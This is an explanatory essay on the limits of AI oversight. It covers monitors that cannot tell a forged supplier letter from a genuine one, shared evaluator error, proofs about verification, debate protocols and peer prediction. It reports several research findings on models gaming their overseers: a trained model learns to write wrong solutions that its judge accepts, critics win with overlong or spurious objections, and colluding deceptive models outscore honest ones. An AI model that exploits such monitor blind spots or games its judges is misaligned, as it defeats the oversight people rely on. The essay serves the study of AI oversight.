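Suppose the supplier file lists an account number ending in 4471 for the pump company. In one situation, the pump company changed banks, wrote to the clerk about it and then sent an invoice for €18,400. In the other, the account belongs to a fraudster who sent the same letter and invoice. The letter, the file, the purchase order and both logs are identical in the two situations, so the auditor and the monitor give the same verdicts, and in the second situation the payment goes to the fraudster.

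Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *The Ineliminable Anchor*. They ask whether an AI system still pursues the goal that people authorised, and they call any departure from that goal drift. They assume that the situations that could arise in the deployment include two with identical records, one with drift and one without, and that the record and the monitor's own fixed settings fully determine its verdict. The monitor therefore gives the same verdict in both situations, although a correct monitor would give different ones.

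Adding monitors doesn't help if they read the same record, because each one also receives the same input twice. A better monitor doesn't help either, because the proof holds even for monitors that no computer could run. The proof also makes no assumption about the system's architecture, size or training.

In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a coding agent has to update a particular service but can reach it only through an alias. If the alias points to another service, the agent can update the wrong one and still receive exactly the responses it would get from the right one. A more familiar example is a bibliography entry, which can have authors, a title, a journal and a year whether or not the paper exists. Li and colleagues cite an audit which found that about one in 277 biomedical papers in early 2026 cited a work that doesn't exist. They also mention a Deloitte report, published by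 the Australian government, that contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Opening the judgment would have been more useful than rereading the report, however many times. The invented quotation came to light only after a university researcher alerted the media.

The proof is short because it uses little more than the fact that a function gives one output for one input. The result depends almost entirely on whether a pair with identical records exists, which Li and colleagues say must be established for each deployment. Some claims have no such pair. For example, the record contains both account numbers, so a closed loop can completely settle the monitor's claim that a transfer matches the approved payment.

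Li and colleagues also work out when extra information is enough. It is enough when any two possible situations with the same record and the same extra information also have the same right verdict. A phone call to the pump company on a reliable number passes this test, because the company will confirm the new account if it is genuine and deny it if it is not. A call to a number that the fraudster planted in the supplier file fails, because somebody says "yes" in both cases.

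The result rules out only certification that is always right, which is a high standard. In the earlier example of 1,000 invoices, about 98% of those that passed every audit were honest, which may be good enough for small sums. But the company can't calculate that figure from its records, because it depends on how common this kind of fraud is.

### An error that every judge makes

Many evaluators give scores instead of verdicts. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove that examining a panel's scores can't reveal one kind of mistake the panel can make.

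Suppose three judges each give draft A 80 points and draft B 60. A may really be 20 points better, or both drafts may deserve 70, with every judge overrating A by 10 points and underrating B by 10. The scores are the same either way. In general, adding any amount to a draft's true quality and subtracting it from every judge's error on that draft leaves the scores unchanged. (Afrin and Shihab require these amounts to average zero across the drafts, as they do here.) Telling the two explanations apart requires a measure of quality from outside the panel or a further assumption about how the judges err.

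Disagreement between the judges gives no warning of such an error. Split each judge's error into a part c that all the judges share and a part u that is the judge's own, and assume that all these parts are independent of one another. For J judges whose own errors have the same variance,

variance of the average score's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J,

expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J.

The second formula doesn't include the shared error, so with four judges and Var(u) = 1, the expected disagreement is 0.75 however large the shared error is. But the variance of the average's error is five times larger when Var(c) = 1 (1.25) than when there is no shared error (0.25).

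A shared error does more damage when a system searches for high scores. If a model writes K drafts and submits the one with the highest average score, it will tend to pick drafts that the judges overrate. Afrin and Shihab put an upper limit of √(2v log K) on the expected overstatement, not counting any offset that affects all the drafts equally. Here v is a bound on the spread of the error in the average score. If that error is normally distributed, v can be its variance, so the limit for 100 drafts is about three standard deviations.

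An outside measure of quality can reveal the shared error only if the measure is itself accurate. Suppose a company grades its panel against one stronger model. Whenever the stronger model is too harsh on a draft, every judge on the panel appears too generous by the same amount, so the company blames the panel for the stronger model's mistake. Afrin and Shihab propose using two outside measures whose errors are unrelated, so that the errors cancel in the calculation. They recommend measures of different kinds, such as an exact verifier and a judge that isn't on the panel. Two closely related language models would be a poor choice because they are likely to make the same errors, as the judges on Kohli's panel of nine did.

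### What agreement adds

This would matter little if agreement were strong evidence in itself, as it often seems to be in everyday life. When several strangers tell the police the same story, people believe it even if no single witness is very trustworthy. The philosopher C. I. Lewis discussed this in 1946, describing "relatively unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story". A witness could tell many false stories, so witnesses who aren't telling the truth are unlikely to hit on the same one. Lewis thought each report must start with at least a little credibility, but BonJour argued in 1985 that the reports need none, so long as they are independent, because enough agreement would leave the truth as the only available explanation.

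Bayes' rule settles much of this. Let A be the claim and let E₁ and E₂ be two reports that A is true. If the reports are independent once the truth of A is fixed, then

odds of A after both reports = odds of A before × P(E₁ | A)/P(E₁ | not A) × P(E₂ | A)/P(E₂ | not A).

Each fraction is the probability of the report if A is true divided by its probability if A is false. A report has no credibility of its own if hearing it alone leaves the probability of A unchanged, which makes its fraction 1. Any number of such fractions multiplied together is still 1, so the reports together also leave the probability of A unchanged. Fractions above 1 compound. Michael Huemer published an argument of this kind against BonJour in 1997, and Erik Olsson gave a more general proof in 2002.

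*Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement* describes a case with ten suspects, each of whom, including Smith, is initially 10% likely to be the criminal. A witness who identifies the criminal only a quarter of the time, and otherwise names one of the other nine suspects at random, names Smith with probability 1/4 if Smith is guilty and 3/4 × 1/9 = 1/12 if Smith is innocent. So the fraction in the formula is 3. One report against Smith raises the probability of guilt from 10% to 25%, two raise it to 50%, three to 75% and four to 90%. Agreement among witnesses who are wrong three times out of four can therefore make guilt probable, which shows how much Lewis got right.

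Witnesses who draw a name from a hat will name Smith with probability 1/10 whether or not Smith is guilty. The ratio of those two probabilities is 1, so the probability that Smith is guilty stays at 10% even if a hundred witnesses name Smith.

That sounds wrong at first, probably for the same reason that BonJour held his view. If a hundred such witnesses all named Smith, a detective would suspect that they weren't drawing from a hat after all. But a detective who thinks the witnesses might know something has already given each report a little credibility, so the first report raises the odds slightly, as Lewis required.

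According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lewis himself used a weaker notion of independence, under which agreement between individually worthless reports can sometimes be evidence. For example, suppose the pump company prints a fresh random number on each invoice and sends the same number to the monitor in a separate message. Neither number alone is evidence that the invoice is genuine, but a match is excellent evidence. The proof doesn't apply here, because for a genuine invoice each number completely determines the other. The match is evidence only because the pump company sent the second number by a route that the forger couldn't use, which makes that number an outside reference.

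Huemer has also changed sides and now regards the 1997 refutation as a mistake. Huemer's newer proposal is that a report lacks credibility if it adds nothing when the other witness fails to give the same report. Agreement can then raise the probability without contradiction. But a single report would also raise it a little before anyone had heard the other witness, because its effect is an average of two cases: some support if the other witness agrees, and none otherwise. Such a report therefore already had some credibility in Lewis's sense. BonJour has meanwhile gradually withdrawn from coherentism.

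The formula applies to AI checkers too. A checker's acceptance supports a claim only if the checker is less likely to accept the claim when it is false than when it is true. The auditor is certain to accept in both situations with the account ending in 4471, so its verdict can't help the company decide between them.

### A gauge tested against its own readings

A loop could still be useful if its components could establish their credibility by testing one another. A case that the philosopher Jonathan Vogel invented in 2000, and that Titelbaum retells in *Tell Me You Love Me*, suggests that they cannot. Roxanne has never checked whether her car's fuel gauge works. One day it reads "full", so she believes the tank is full and notes that the gauge was right. The next day it reads a quarter, so she believes the tank is a quarter full and notes that the gauge was right again. After ten days she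 has a record of ten correct readings and concludes that the gauge is reliable.

Vogel aimed the example at reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Roxanne's gauge happens to be reliable, so the theory seems to imply that each of her beliefs about the tank is justified, and that her conclusion about the gauge is too. But she has learned nothing about the gauge, because one stuck on "full" would also have scored ten out of ten. A perfect score was certain whether or not the gauge worked, so the fraction in the formula is 1.

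A company makes Roxanne's mistake if it measures the auditor's accuracy by counting how many approvals match the supplier file. The auditor uses that file to decide what to approve, so it scores 100% even when the file is wrong.

Two components can do somewhat better than one gauge. Suppose Roxanne's car had two dials connected to the same float in the tank. If the dials disagreed, at least one of them would be wrong. Because they could have disagreed, their agreement is some evidence that neither dial is faulty, but it is no evidence that the float isn't stuck. Similarly, the auditor and the monitor can learn from each other's logs that one of them skipped a rule or a comparison. A closed loop is therefore better at justifying rejections than acceptances. A contradiction in the record proves that something is wrong, whoever owns the account, but a record without contradictions is consistent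 with both the honest letter and the forged one.

### Why two theories can't prove each other consistent

Mathematics has a clear example of a loop that fails to justify its own verdicts. A formal theory consists of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them. It is consistent if it never proves a contradiction, and an inconsistent theory is useless because it proves everything. Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem (1931) applies to theories with enough arithmetic to describe their own proofs. *Theorems of Tarski's Undefinability and Godel's Second Incompleteness* (2015) explains that if such a theory is consistent and meets some standard conditions on how it represents provability, it can't prove the sentence that expresses its own consistency.

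Two consistent theories, S and T, that contain enough arithmetic cannot prove each other consistent either. Suppose that S proves "T is consistent" and T proves "S is consistent".

1. T's proof that S is consistent is a finite string of symbols, and S has enough arithmetic to verify it. So S proves "T proves that S is consistent".
2. If S were inconsistent, some finite string would be a proof of a contradiction in S, and T could verify that string. T would then prove that S is inconsistent. S can carry out this reasoning, so S proves "if S is inconsistent, then T proves that S is inconsistent".
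3. Putting these together, S proves "if S is inconsistent, then T proves both that S is consistent and that it isn't". In other words, S proves "if S is inconsistent, then so is T".
4. By assumption, S also proves that T is consistent. So S proves that S is consistent.
5. By Gödel's theorem, a consistent S can't prove this. The assumption was therefore false.

A longer loop fails in the same way. If S proves that T is consistent, and T proves that U is consistent, then the same steps let S prove that U is consistent. By going round the loop, S eventually proves its own consistency, which contradicts Gödel's theorem.

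In an infinite sequence of consistent theories, each can prove the next consistent, which is impossible in a loop. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (2025) states that such sequences exist for reasonable, consistent theories. A note from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, constructs one from Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. Theory number n adds one axiom: if n is not the code of a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, the usual axioms for set theory, then theory number n + 1 is consistent. For any particular n, Peano arithmetic can prove by calculation that n isn't the code of such a proof, so theory n proves the next theory consistent.

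This works only if ZFC is consistent, an assumption from outside the line that none of its theories has to prove. The note also mentions an earlier sequence in which each theory could trust whatever the next one proved. Those theories were consistent but unsound, meaning they proved something false. So even if every theory in an infinite line can trust the next, the theories may still be wrong.

The mutual-consistency result applies only to systems that work by formal proof, and only when each must prove the other free of contradictions. It doesn't cover an auditor that runs on a language model, because such an auditor isn't a formal theory and its approval of a payment isn't a theorem. Even for proof-based systems, the result doesn't prevent S from proving that T's comparison program never passes two different account numbers as matching, or T from proving something equally specific about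 a program that S uses.

Gödel's theorem also allows a consistency proof in a third theory, which need not be stronger in every respect. *Gödel's second incompleteness theorem* gives the example of basic arithmetic with "ZFC is consistent" as an extra axiom, which is neither stronger nor weaker than ZFC. This proof isn't very interesting because it assumes what it proves. There are better ones, but they also use a theory other than the one in question.

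Even if a theory could prove its own consistency, the proof would be worthless as evidence. The course notes *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* point out that an inconsistent theory also proves its own consistency, because it proves everything. Such a proof has the same flaw as Roxanne's ten correct readings, since a bad theory would supply it too. A company also wants far more than consistency from its checkers. A theory with the axiom "account 4471 belongs to the pump company" can be consistent even if the account belongs to a fraudster.

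Li and colleagues use Alan Turing's 1939 work to connect this kind of result with oversight. Turing took a theory, added the statement of its consistency as a new axiom, and repeated this past infinitely many steps. Adding each axiom is mechanical, but no mechanical test can always identify which ways of continuing are valid. Li and colleagues write that oversight "faces the same divide", because AI monitors are mechanical too. The comparison is loose, because no computer could ever perform the test missing from Turing's procedure, while the auditor is missing a fact about a bank account that a phone call can supply.

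### Whether the regress is ungrounded

Two papers from 2026 argue that if a loop can't justify itself, putting a better evaluator above it doesn't help, because each added evaluator raises the same problem.

In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Ahmed Mahran, of the software company Incorta, describes an evaluator by the distinctions it can draw. An evaluator must give the same verdict on inputs it can't tell apart. It therefore can't find its own blind spots unaided, because it can't detect that those inputs differ. Another evaluator that draws the missing distinction can find the blind spot, but that evaluator has limits of its own. Mahran concludes that the regress of evaluators "has no privileged end point".

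This is correct, but its importance depends on the claim. Mahran mainly asks whether tests can show that a model *lacks* an ability. A model that draws at least every distinction its evaluator draws can in principle behave exactly like a weaker model, and no behavioural test will then reveal the difference. A pass from an evaluator that is too crude for the task also looks the same as a pass from an adequate one. To conclude that a model hides nothing, one would need to know the evaluator's limits, and then the limits of whatever measured them.

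Paying an invoice requires much less, because the company has to distinguish the pump company's account only from other accounts. If a phone call does that, the other distinctions it would miss don't matter.

Mahran's results support this more limited reading. An additional monitor lets a group tell more situations apart exactly when it separates two that all the existing monitors confuse. The auditor and the monitor, for example, both confuse the two letters about account 4471. Mahran also considers a system that controls one source of information, such as the written trace of its reasoning. If the evaluator compares the sources and the others stay accurate, the system can use its source to hide only differences that none of the others reveal. So a log that the planner can't write to may be worth more than a deeper study of the planner's explanations.

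These theorems simplify an evaluator to something that always gives the same reply to the same input and remembers nothing between inputs. Within that model, the regress argument shows that nobody has certified the limits of whichever evaluator comes last. This is the trilemma's option of stopping at something unchecked, though some stopping points may still be better than others.

### Whether the regress is undecidable at every level

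Jose Pascual Gumbau Mezquita makes a stronger claim in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, that no algorithm can always decide whether the safety status of an AI system that rewrites itself will stay the same after its next change. Gumbau derives this from Rice's theorem of 1953, which concerns properties of what a program computes rather than how it is written. According to the theorem, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has a given property of this kind, unless all programs have the property or none do.

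Gumbau then considers a tower of supervisors, each checking the one below it. A supervisor simpler than the system it supervises will miss some of what the system can do. One capable enough must itself be a general, self-modifying program, so the same theorem applies to it, to its supervisor, and so on. Gumbau concludes that a finite tower always has an uncertified top and that an infinite one never reaches a level where certification becomes decidable.

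Li and colleagues have a simpler argument for a similar limit, based on Turing's proof that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it eventually halts. For any program, they construct a system that pursues its authorised goal while simulating that program step by step. If the simulated program halts, the system permanently switches to another goal. An algorithm that could always decide whether such a system keeps its goal for ever could also decide whether any program halts, which is impossible. Combining verifiers in a panel, chain or loop doesn't avoid this limit, because one computer can simulate any combination of computable verifiers.

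Even with the system's complete description, a verifier can't always work out what the system will do. This limit differs from the one in the shared-record argument, where an infinitely powerful monitor would still fail because the record lacks a fact.

Both proofs concern a verifier that must handle every program in a very large class, always give an answer and never be wrong. A company needs answers only about the programs it runs, and for many programs those are easy to get. For example, a program that only prints "hello" clearly halts, even though no algorithm solves the halting problem in general. A competent programmer can also prove that a few lines of code comparing two account numbers always finish and accept only exact matches.

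Undecidability is a property of an infinite collection of questions. Any single yes-or-no question is decidable, because one of two trivial programs, one that always prints "yes" and one that always prints "no", gives the right answer, even if nobody knows which. So in the tower argument, Gumbau is wrong to infer from the undecidability of the whole collection that the correctness of the particular supervisor at the top is undecidable. Perhaps nobody can prove that this supervisor will keep working correctly, but showing that would require studying the supervisor itself.

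Elsewhere Gumbau accepts most of this reply's premises. Gumbau agrees that an exhaustive search can settle whether one fixed, finite system is safe, and that whether a deployed system ever evolves past its verifier is an empirical question that no general theorem can answer in advance. Gumbau adds that the search may be too long to finish. Chess is finite, for example, but nobody can examine every position. This is a serious obstacle for large AI systems, but it is a worst-case result, and short programs with narrow tasks are often far from the worst case.

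The premise that a supervisor must be as general as the system it supervises is also doubtful. A supervisor would need something like that generality to predict everything the planner might do, but the monitor only has to check each transfer before the bank executes it. Gumbau objects that simple supervisors see only a finite sample of behaviour, and that some program will behave well on that sample and badly elsewhere. In one construction, the tests cover every input up to some number, and the program fails on the next one. When the tests are extended to include that input, the program changes too and fails on the one after it.

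This is a good reason not to treat past tests as proof of future safety. But it doesn't apply to a check that covers every action as it happens, because then no action falls outside the sample. The tradeoff is that such a monitor can support only a narrow claim.

So these theorems leave open whether a particular chain of checks can end, and some chains clearly can. They are more useful as a guide to what a company must give up. The company can forbid the system to change itself, or allow only a small set of changes that the company understands. It can stop the system after each change and verify the new version before restarting it, which takes time. It can also let the verifier return "unknown". A verifier that accepts only what it can prove never has to accept an unsafe system, but it will sometimes reject a safe one. If it can't decide whether a new version of the planner is safe, the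 company keeps the old version and may lose a safe improvement.

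## What cross-examination can establish

The auditor and the monitor can find a skipped rule by reading each other's logs. Questions can reveal more than logs because they produce new answers, some of which may contradict each other. The simplest such test needs no judge or answer key.

### Asking about the opposite

A person can ask a checker whether 61 is smaller than 72 and, separately, whether 61 is larger than 72. Exactly one of these claims is true, so if the checker accepts both, the person can tell that it made an error without knowing any arithmetic. Gorbett and colleagues use such pairs to find errors that two models share. If both models accept both claims, they have accepted the same false claim, whichever one it is.

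Suppose two models judge 100 pairs of contradictory claims, one true and one false, and both accept the false claim in ten pairs. In six of the ten, both also accept the true claim, and these contradictions prove that the models share at least six errors. In the other four, both reject the true claim, so their answers are consistent but backwards. Without an answer key, these answers look the same as those of two models that are both right. Swapping the labels "true" and "false" in the key would turn the shared error into a shared success without changing the models' answers, so no further analysis of those answers could identify the four errors.

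How much the test catches depends on the checker. When Gorbett and colleagues used the models' text answers, contradictions revealed between 71% and 98% of shared errors, depending on the dataset. This was partly because the models answered yes too often, and correcting for that lowered the range to between 30% and 78%. For probes of the models' internal activations, the range was 5% to 77%. A model trained to answer opposite claims consistently will rarely give contradictory answers, so nearly all of its remaining errors will be ones this test misses.

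The pairs also need careful wording. "The company owes the pump supplier €18,400" and "the company owes the pump supplier nothing" are both false if the debt is €9,000. Even a well-worded pair about who owns account 4471 wouldn't expose the forged invoice, because an auditor that relies on the altered supplier file will judge both claims wrongly.

### Narrowing a dispute to one small claim

Contradictions are easier to find when somebody gains by looking for them. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue in front of a human judge. Both systems answer the same question and then take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which one gave the most true and useful information. One system's win is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The proposal depends on the claim that in debate "it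 is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

Their example of counting prime numbers shows why this might be so. Call the systems Alice and Bob, and suppose Alice says there are seven primes from 1 to 16. There are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but the judge hasn't counted them.

1. Alice has to give a count for each half of the range, and says four from 1 to 8 and three from 9 to 16. The judge checks that the counts add up to seven.
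2. Bob disputes the count for 9 to 16. Alice splits it into one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16.
3. Bob disputes the count for 13 to 16. Alice splits it into one prime from 13 to 14 and one from 15 to 16.
4. Bob disputes the count for 15 to 16. Alice says that 15 is prime and 16 is not.
5. The judge divides 15 by 3, and Alice loses.

Alice could have hidden the extra prime elsewhere, but the counts must add up at every step, so at least one of them is always wrong. For a million numbers, the debate needs about twenty splits, and the judge still tests only one number.

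Debates in ordinary language can narrow in the same way. In another of their examples, Alice recommends a holiday in Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge never has to compare everything about the two places. But a judge who stopped listening after Alice's objection would have picked Alaska, so the debate should continue until one side has no useful reply.

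At the company with the forged invoice, a second model could argue against the payment. When the auditor points out that the account is in the supplier file, the second model replies that a clerk changed the file last month. The auditor cites the letter requesting the change, and the second model answers that nobody confirmed the letter. The finance officer now has to settle only whether the pump company wrote it.

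The debate can't settle that question, because the record would be the same either way. Irving and colleagues give the example of a coin flip, whose result nobody can usefully debate if the coin is never revealed. Still, the debate has spared the officer a lot of reading, and the officer now knows which phone call to make.

### How far a weak judge can reach

Irving and colleagues use complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory they require, to describe how much debate helps a judge. They replace the human with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Without help, this judge can solve problems in the class P. If an AI supplies an answer with evidence that the judge can check, the judge can handle problems in the class NP. If an opponent can then attack the answer, the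 judge can handle problems beyond NP, and each further turn adds another level of difficulty.

If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the question's length, debate can solve any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. These include counting primes and finding perfect play in a version of Go with a limit on turns.

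The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge makes no mistakes. Irving and colleagues therefore describe the comparison with real systems as an analogy. Unlimited computing power is an especially strong assumption, because an honest debater may need exponentially many steps. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) removes this assumption with protocols in which the honest debater can win using only a polynomial number of steps. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues explain the disadvantage in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). The debaters must write out the whole argument in a form people can judge, whereas Alice and Bob only had to examine a small part of it.

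A judge may need to read only a little of a debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) measures the work of oversight by how many bits of the transcript a judge must inspect to decide correctly, and concludes that even complex tasks may require very little human judgment.

### Arguments too complex to refute

Bob won the argument about primes by finding the wrong count at each step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a similar dispute in which nobody can find the error. Alice claims that a number with hundreds of digits is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. She divides the range where the smaller factor could lie into ten intervals and claims that none contains a factor. Bob can use a fast standard test to show that the number isn't prime, so he knows that one of the ten claims is false. But he can't tell which one, because there is no known way to factor such a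 number in a reasonable time. If he challenges the wrong interval, Alice can win with a false answer.

In the problem of obfuscated arguments, a dishonest debater splits an easy question into parts that are too hard for anyone to check. Barnes reported in 2020 that such arguments had arisen naturally in debate experiments.

Prover-estimator debate makes Bob's job easier. Alice, the prover, still splits the claim into parts, but Bob, the estimator, only has to estimate how likely the parts are to be true, separately and together, rather than find the false one. Alice then picks a part and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. She splits that part in turn, and the process repeats until a human judges the last small claim. Alice gains from a disagreement only if she is right about the direction of Bob's error, and she gains more if the error is larger.

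In the example, Bob can say that exactly one of the ten claims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. Each claim then has a 90% chance of being true, but they can't all be true, so Bob can still reject Alice's conclusion. Alice can't find the factor either, and will probably pick an interval without one. Bob's 90% is then only 10 percentage points too low, so Alice gains little. If she does the same at the next level, Bob's error shrinks to about one percentage point.

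Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can beat a dishonest prover on average, even when nobody can find the flaw in the prover's argument. The estimator needs more computing power than the prover, by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of parts in each split, so each split must have only a few parts.

They also prove that an honest prover can beat any estimator if the prover can solve all the parts and the argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each part is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. Suppose the claim is that most studies of a drug find that it works, and two thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the claim, so ρ is 4. If a claim needs all ten of its parts to be true, ρ is 10, because a 10% chance of error in each part can make the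 conclusion certain to fail, as happened with the ten intervals.

If every argument for a true claim is too unstable, the protocol rejects the claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept these false rejections because the protocol can't distinguish such arguments from dishonest ones. An early version of their paper defined stability incorrectly, which made the main result wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who are now coauthors, found and fixed the mistake.

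### Experiments with people and models as judges

The theorems don't establish how well real judges would do. In many of the experiments before 2025, debaters argued about a text that the judge couldn't read. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) summarise the results in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. Debates of one or two turns didn't significantly help judges in 2022. In 2023, debates between skilled people helped, but debates between copies of GPT-4 didn't. By 2024, AI debaters also helped when they had information the judge lacked, but results were mixed when they didn't. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that the benefit shrank when judges could read the text themselves. So some of it came from debaters quoting evidence, which is useful but isn't the same as helping a judge check an argument.

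Elasky and colleagues tested debate without hidden evidence. A strong model wrote a program or solved a logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. They compared this with consultancy, in which the judge hears only from the model that wrote the solution. Debate improved the judge's F1 score, averaged over correct and incorrect solutions, by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 points. The other two pairings showed no benefit.

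Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge tested the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. Rebuttals between the models added no measurable benefit, so a single critique gave most of the benefit with less computation. This explanation of when debate helps is still a hypothesis because it rests on only five pairings.

People may gain more from debate than weak models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 human judgments on scientific and technological topics that few people know well. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half of them began with a false belief about the general topic. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy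 did not really change when a single copy argued for one statement (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

Debate therefore seems to correct some false beliefs, but 57.6% isn't much better than a coin toss. Groups that used weighted votes did better, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. Carro and colleagues also say the benefit carried over to related questions, but the rise there, from 50.6% to 58.4%, could easily be due to chance. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could also be due to chance.

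Human biases may help to explain the modest scores. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) found that most judges sided with a debater whose arguments played on a bias. Noticing the bias didn't seem to protect them. Judges who alluded to one chose the biased debater in 8 of 13 cases, compared with 104 of 162 for those who mentioned neither a bias nor another flaw in the reasoning. Judges who based their decision on inconsistencies chose the biased debater in only 2 of 8 cases, compared with 119 of 188 for everyone else. This suggests that looking for contradictions helps, but eight cases is a small sample.

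To study how a model learns from debates, Kenton and colleagues trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge and no answer key. When the judge read only the solutions, the model learned to write wrong ones that the judge accepted. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, even as its reward kept rising. In the debate version, the same model also learned to write critiques, and it received a higher reward for a critique when the judge rejected the solution. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and held up through much more training. Training with the answer key reached 77.3%, so debate closed 45% of the gap between training without critiques and training with the answer key.

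The critic could exploit the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, critiques grew much longer and won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long answers. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting critiques to 150 words, but such a limit can cut short a good objection. In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

In both Carro's and Kenton's experiments, one model played both sides. A critic can object only to mistakes it recognises, so it may never point out an error that both sides share. Even different models share many errors.

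### Questioning components separately

Detectives usually prefer to question suspects separately, whereas debaters can read each other's statements. *Multi-Prover Interactive Proofs* (Ben-Or, Goldwasser and colleagues, 1988) turned separate questioning into a method of proof. Two provers try to convince a verifier that a claim is true. They may have unlimited computing power and may agree on a strategy beforehand, but they can't communicate once the questions start. The verifier has much less computing power, but it can choose its questions at random.

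A single prover can adjust each answer to fit the earlier questions. In *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols*, Babai, Fortnow and Lund explain how a second prover prevents this. The verifier puts all its questions to prover A, then picks one at random and asks prover B. Prover B doesn't know what else the verifier asked, so its answer can depend only on that question. If prover A adjusts its answers to fit earlier questions, at least one will differ from the answer B would give. With 100 questions, the verifier has at least a 1% chance of picking a question on which they differ. After 500 repetitions, the chance that it has never picked one is below 1%.

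With two isolated provers, a polynomial-time verifier can check claims about any problem in NEXP, a class where even a correct solution may be exponentially long. With one prover, it can check only claims about problems in PSPACE, the same class as debate. A verifier with two isolated provers will also very probably reject a false claim even if both provers are dishonest, whereas a debate needs someone to argue for the truth.

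All of this depends on keeping the provers apart. *Zero-Knowledge Multi-Prover Interactive Proofs* warns that banning direct messages isn't enough, because provers might pass information through the verifier's own questions. The auditor and the monitor read each other's logs, so they aren't isolated. Two copies of the same model could count as isolated, since the theorem lets the provers agree on everything in advance. But the theorem covers only mathematical claims about an input that the verifier also has, so it doesn't cover a claim about who owns a bank account.

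### Scoring reports against other reports

Many claims have no proof, and two honest checkers may disagree about them. If a company rewarded auditors for agreeing, they could earn the full reward by approving every invoice unread. Peer prediction can avoid rewarding such uninformative agreement by scoring a report on how much it helps to predict someone else's.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply this method to language models. Suppose auditors A and B answer the same question. Another model, called the expert, estimates how likely B's answer is, first without and then with A's answer. A's score is

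log P(B's answer | A's answer) − log P(B's answer).

If A's answer raises the probability from 50% to 80%, A scores 0.47, using natural logarithms. If it lowers the probability to 25%, A scores −0.69. If everyone always approves, the expert is already certain that B will approve, so A scores zero.

If all the models start from the same prior probabilities, honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that no model can expect to gain by lying while the others are honest. No other equilibrium gives a higher expected score. Qiu and colleagues prove an approximate version of this result for models with different priors, if there are many models and they come from the same varied population.

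"Honest" here means that a model reports its own answer, which may be wrong, so auditors that all trust the altered supplier file can be honest and still predict one another's wrong reports very well. Other strategies can score as well as honesty. If every auditor swapped "genuine" and "forged", their reports would be just as useful for predicting one another, and an expert that expected the swap would give the same scores. The same ambiguity hid four of the ten shared errors in the test with opposite claims.

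Qiu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give deceptive answers, then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores, which restored most of its lost accuracy. The expert had 135 million parameters, yet this worked better than rewards from a 7-billion-parameter model that judged the answers directly. In a separate test, direct judges did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than a hundredfold.

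The method was less reliable on some subjects. Across topics within mathematics, the correlation between a model's average score and its accuracy was 0.80. In the humanities it was 0.02, and in general knowledge it was −0.56, so higher scores there tended to go with lower accuracy. The method could also do worse with a larger expert. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, the scores for individual answers correlated slightly negatively with correctness, while scores from a direct judge of the same size correlated positively.

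Collusion remains an open problem. In a test with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, honest models scored higher when only one participant was deceptive, but deceptive models scored higher when two or three were. With a much smaller expert, honest models still scored higher when two participants were deceptive, and results were mixed when three were. A company would therefore need some other reason to believe that most participants are honest before relying on such scores.

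## Where a chain of checks can end in proof, measurement or known answers

A company that can't assume its models are honest needs at least one check that would work even if none of them were. That check can be a proof, an instrument reading, or a test whose answers the models have never seen. Each settles only some claims, so the company has to know which ones a pass settles.

### What a pass guarantees

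Yin (2026), in *Grading the Graders*, ranks checks by where their specification comes from and what a pass guarantees. Applied to the payment agent, the six levels look like this:

| Level | Source of the specification | What a pass guarantees | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | A model's own word | Nothing | The planner reports that it has checked the invoice |
| L1 | A fixed rule taken from the text or code | The text matches the rule | A program finds an account number and a total on the invoice |
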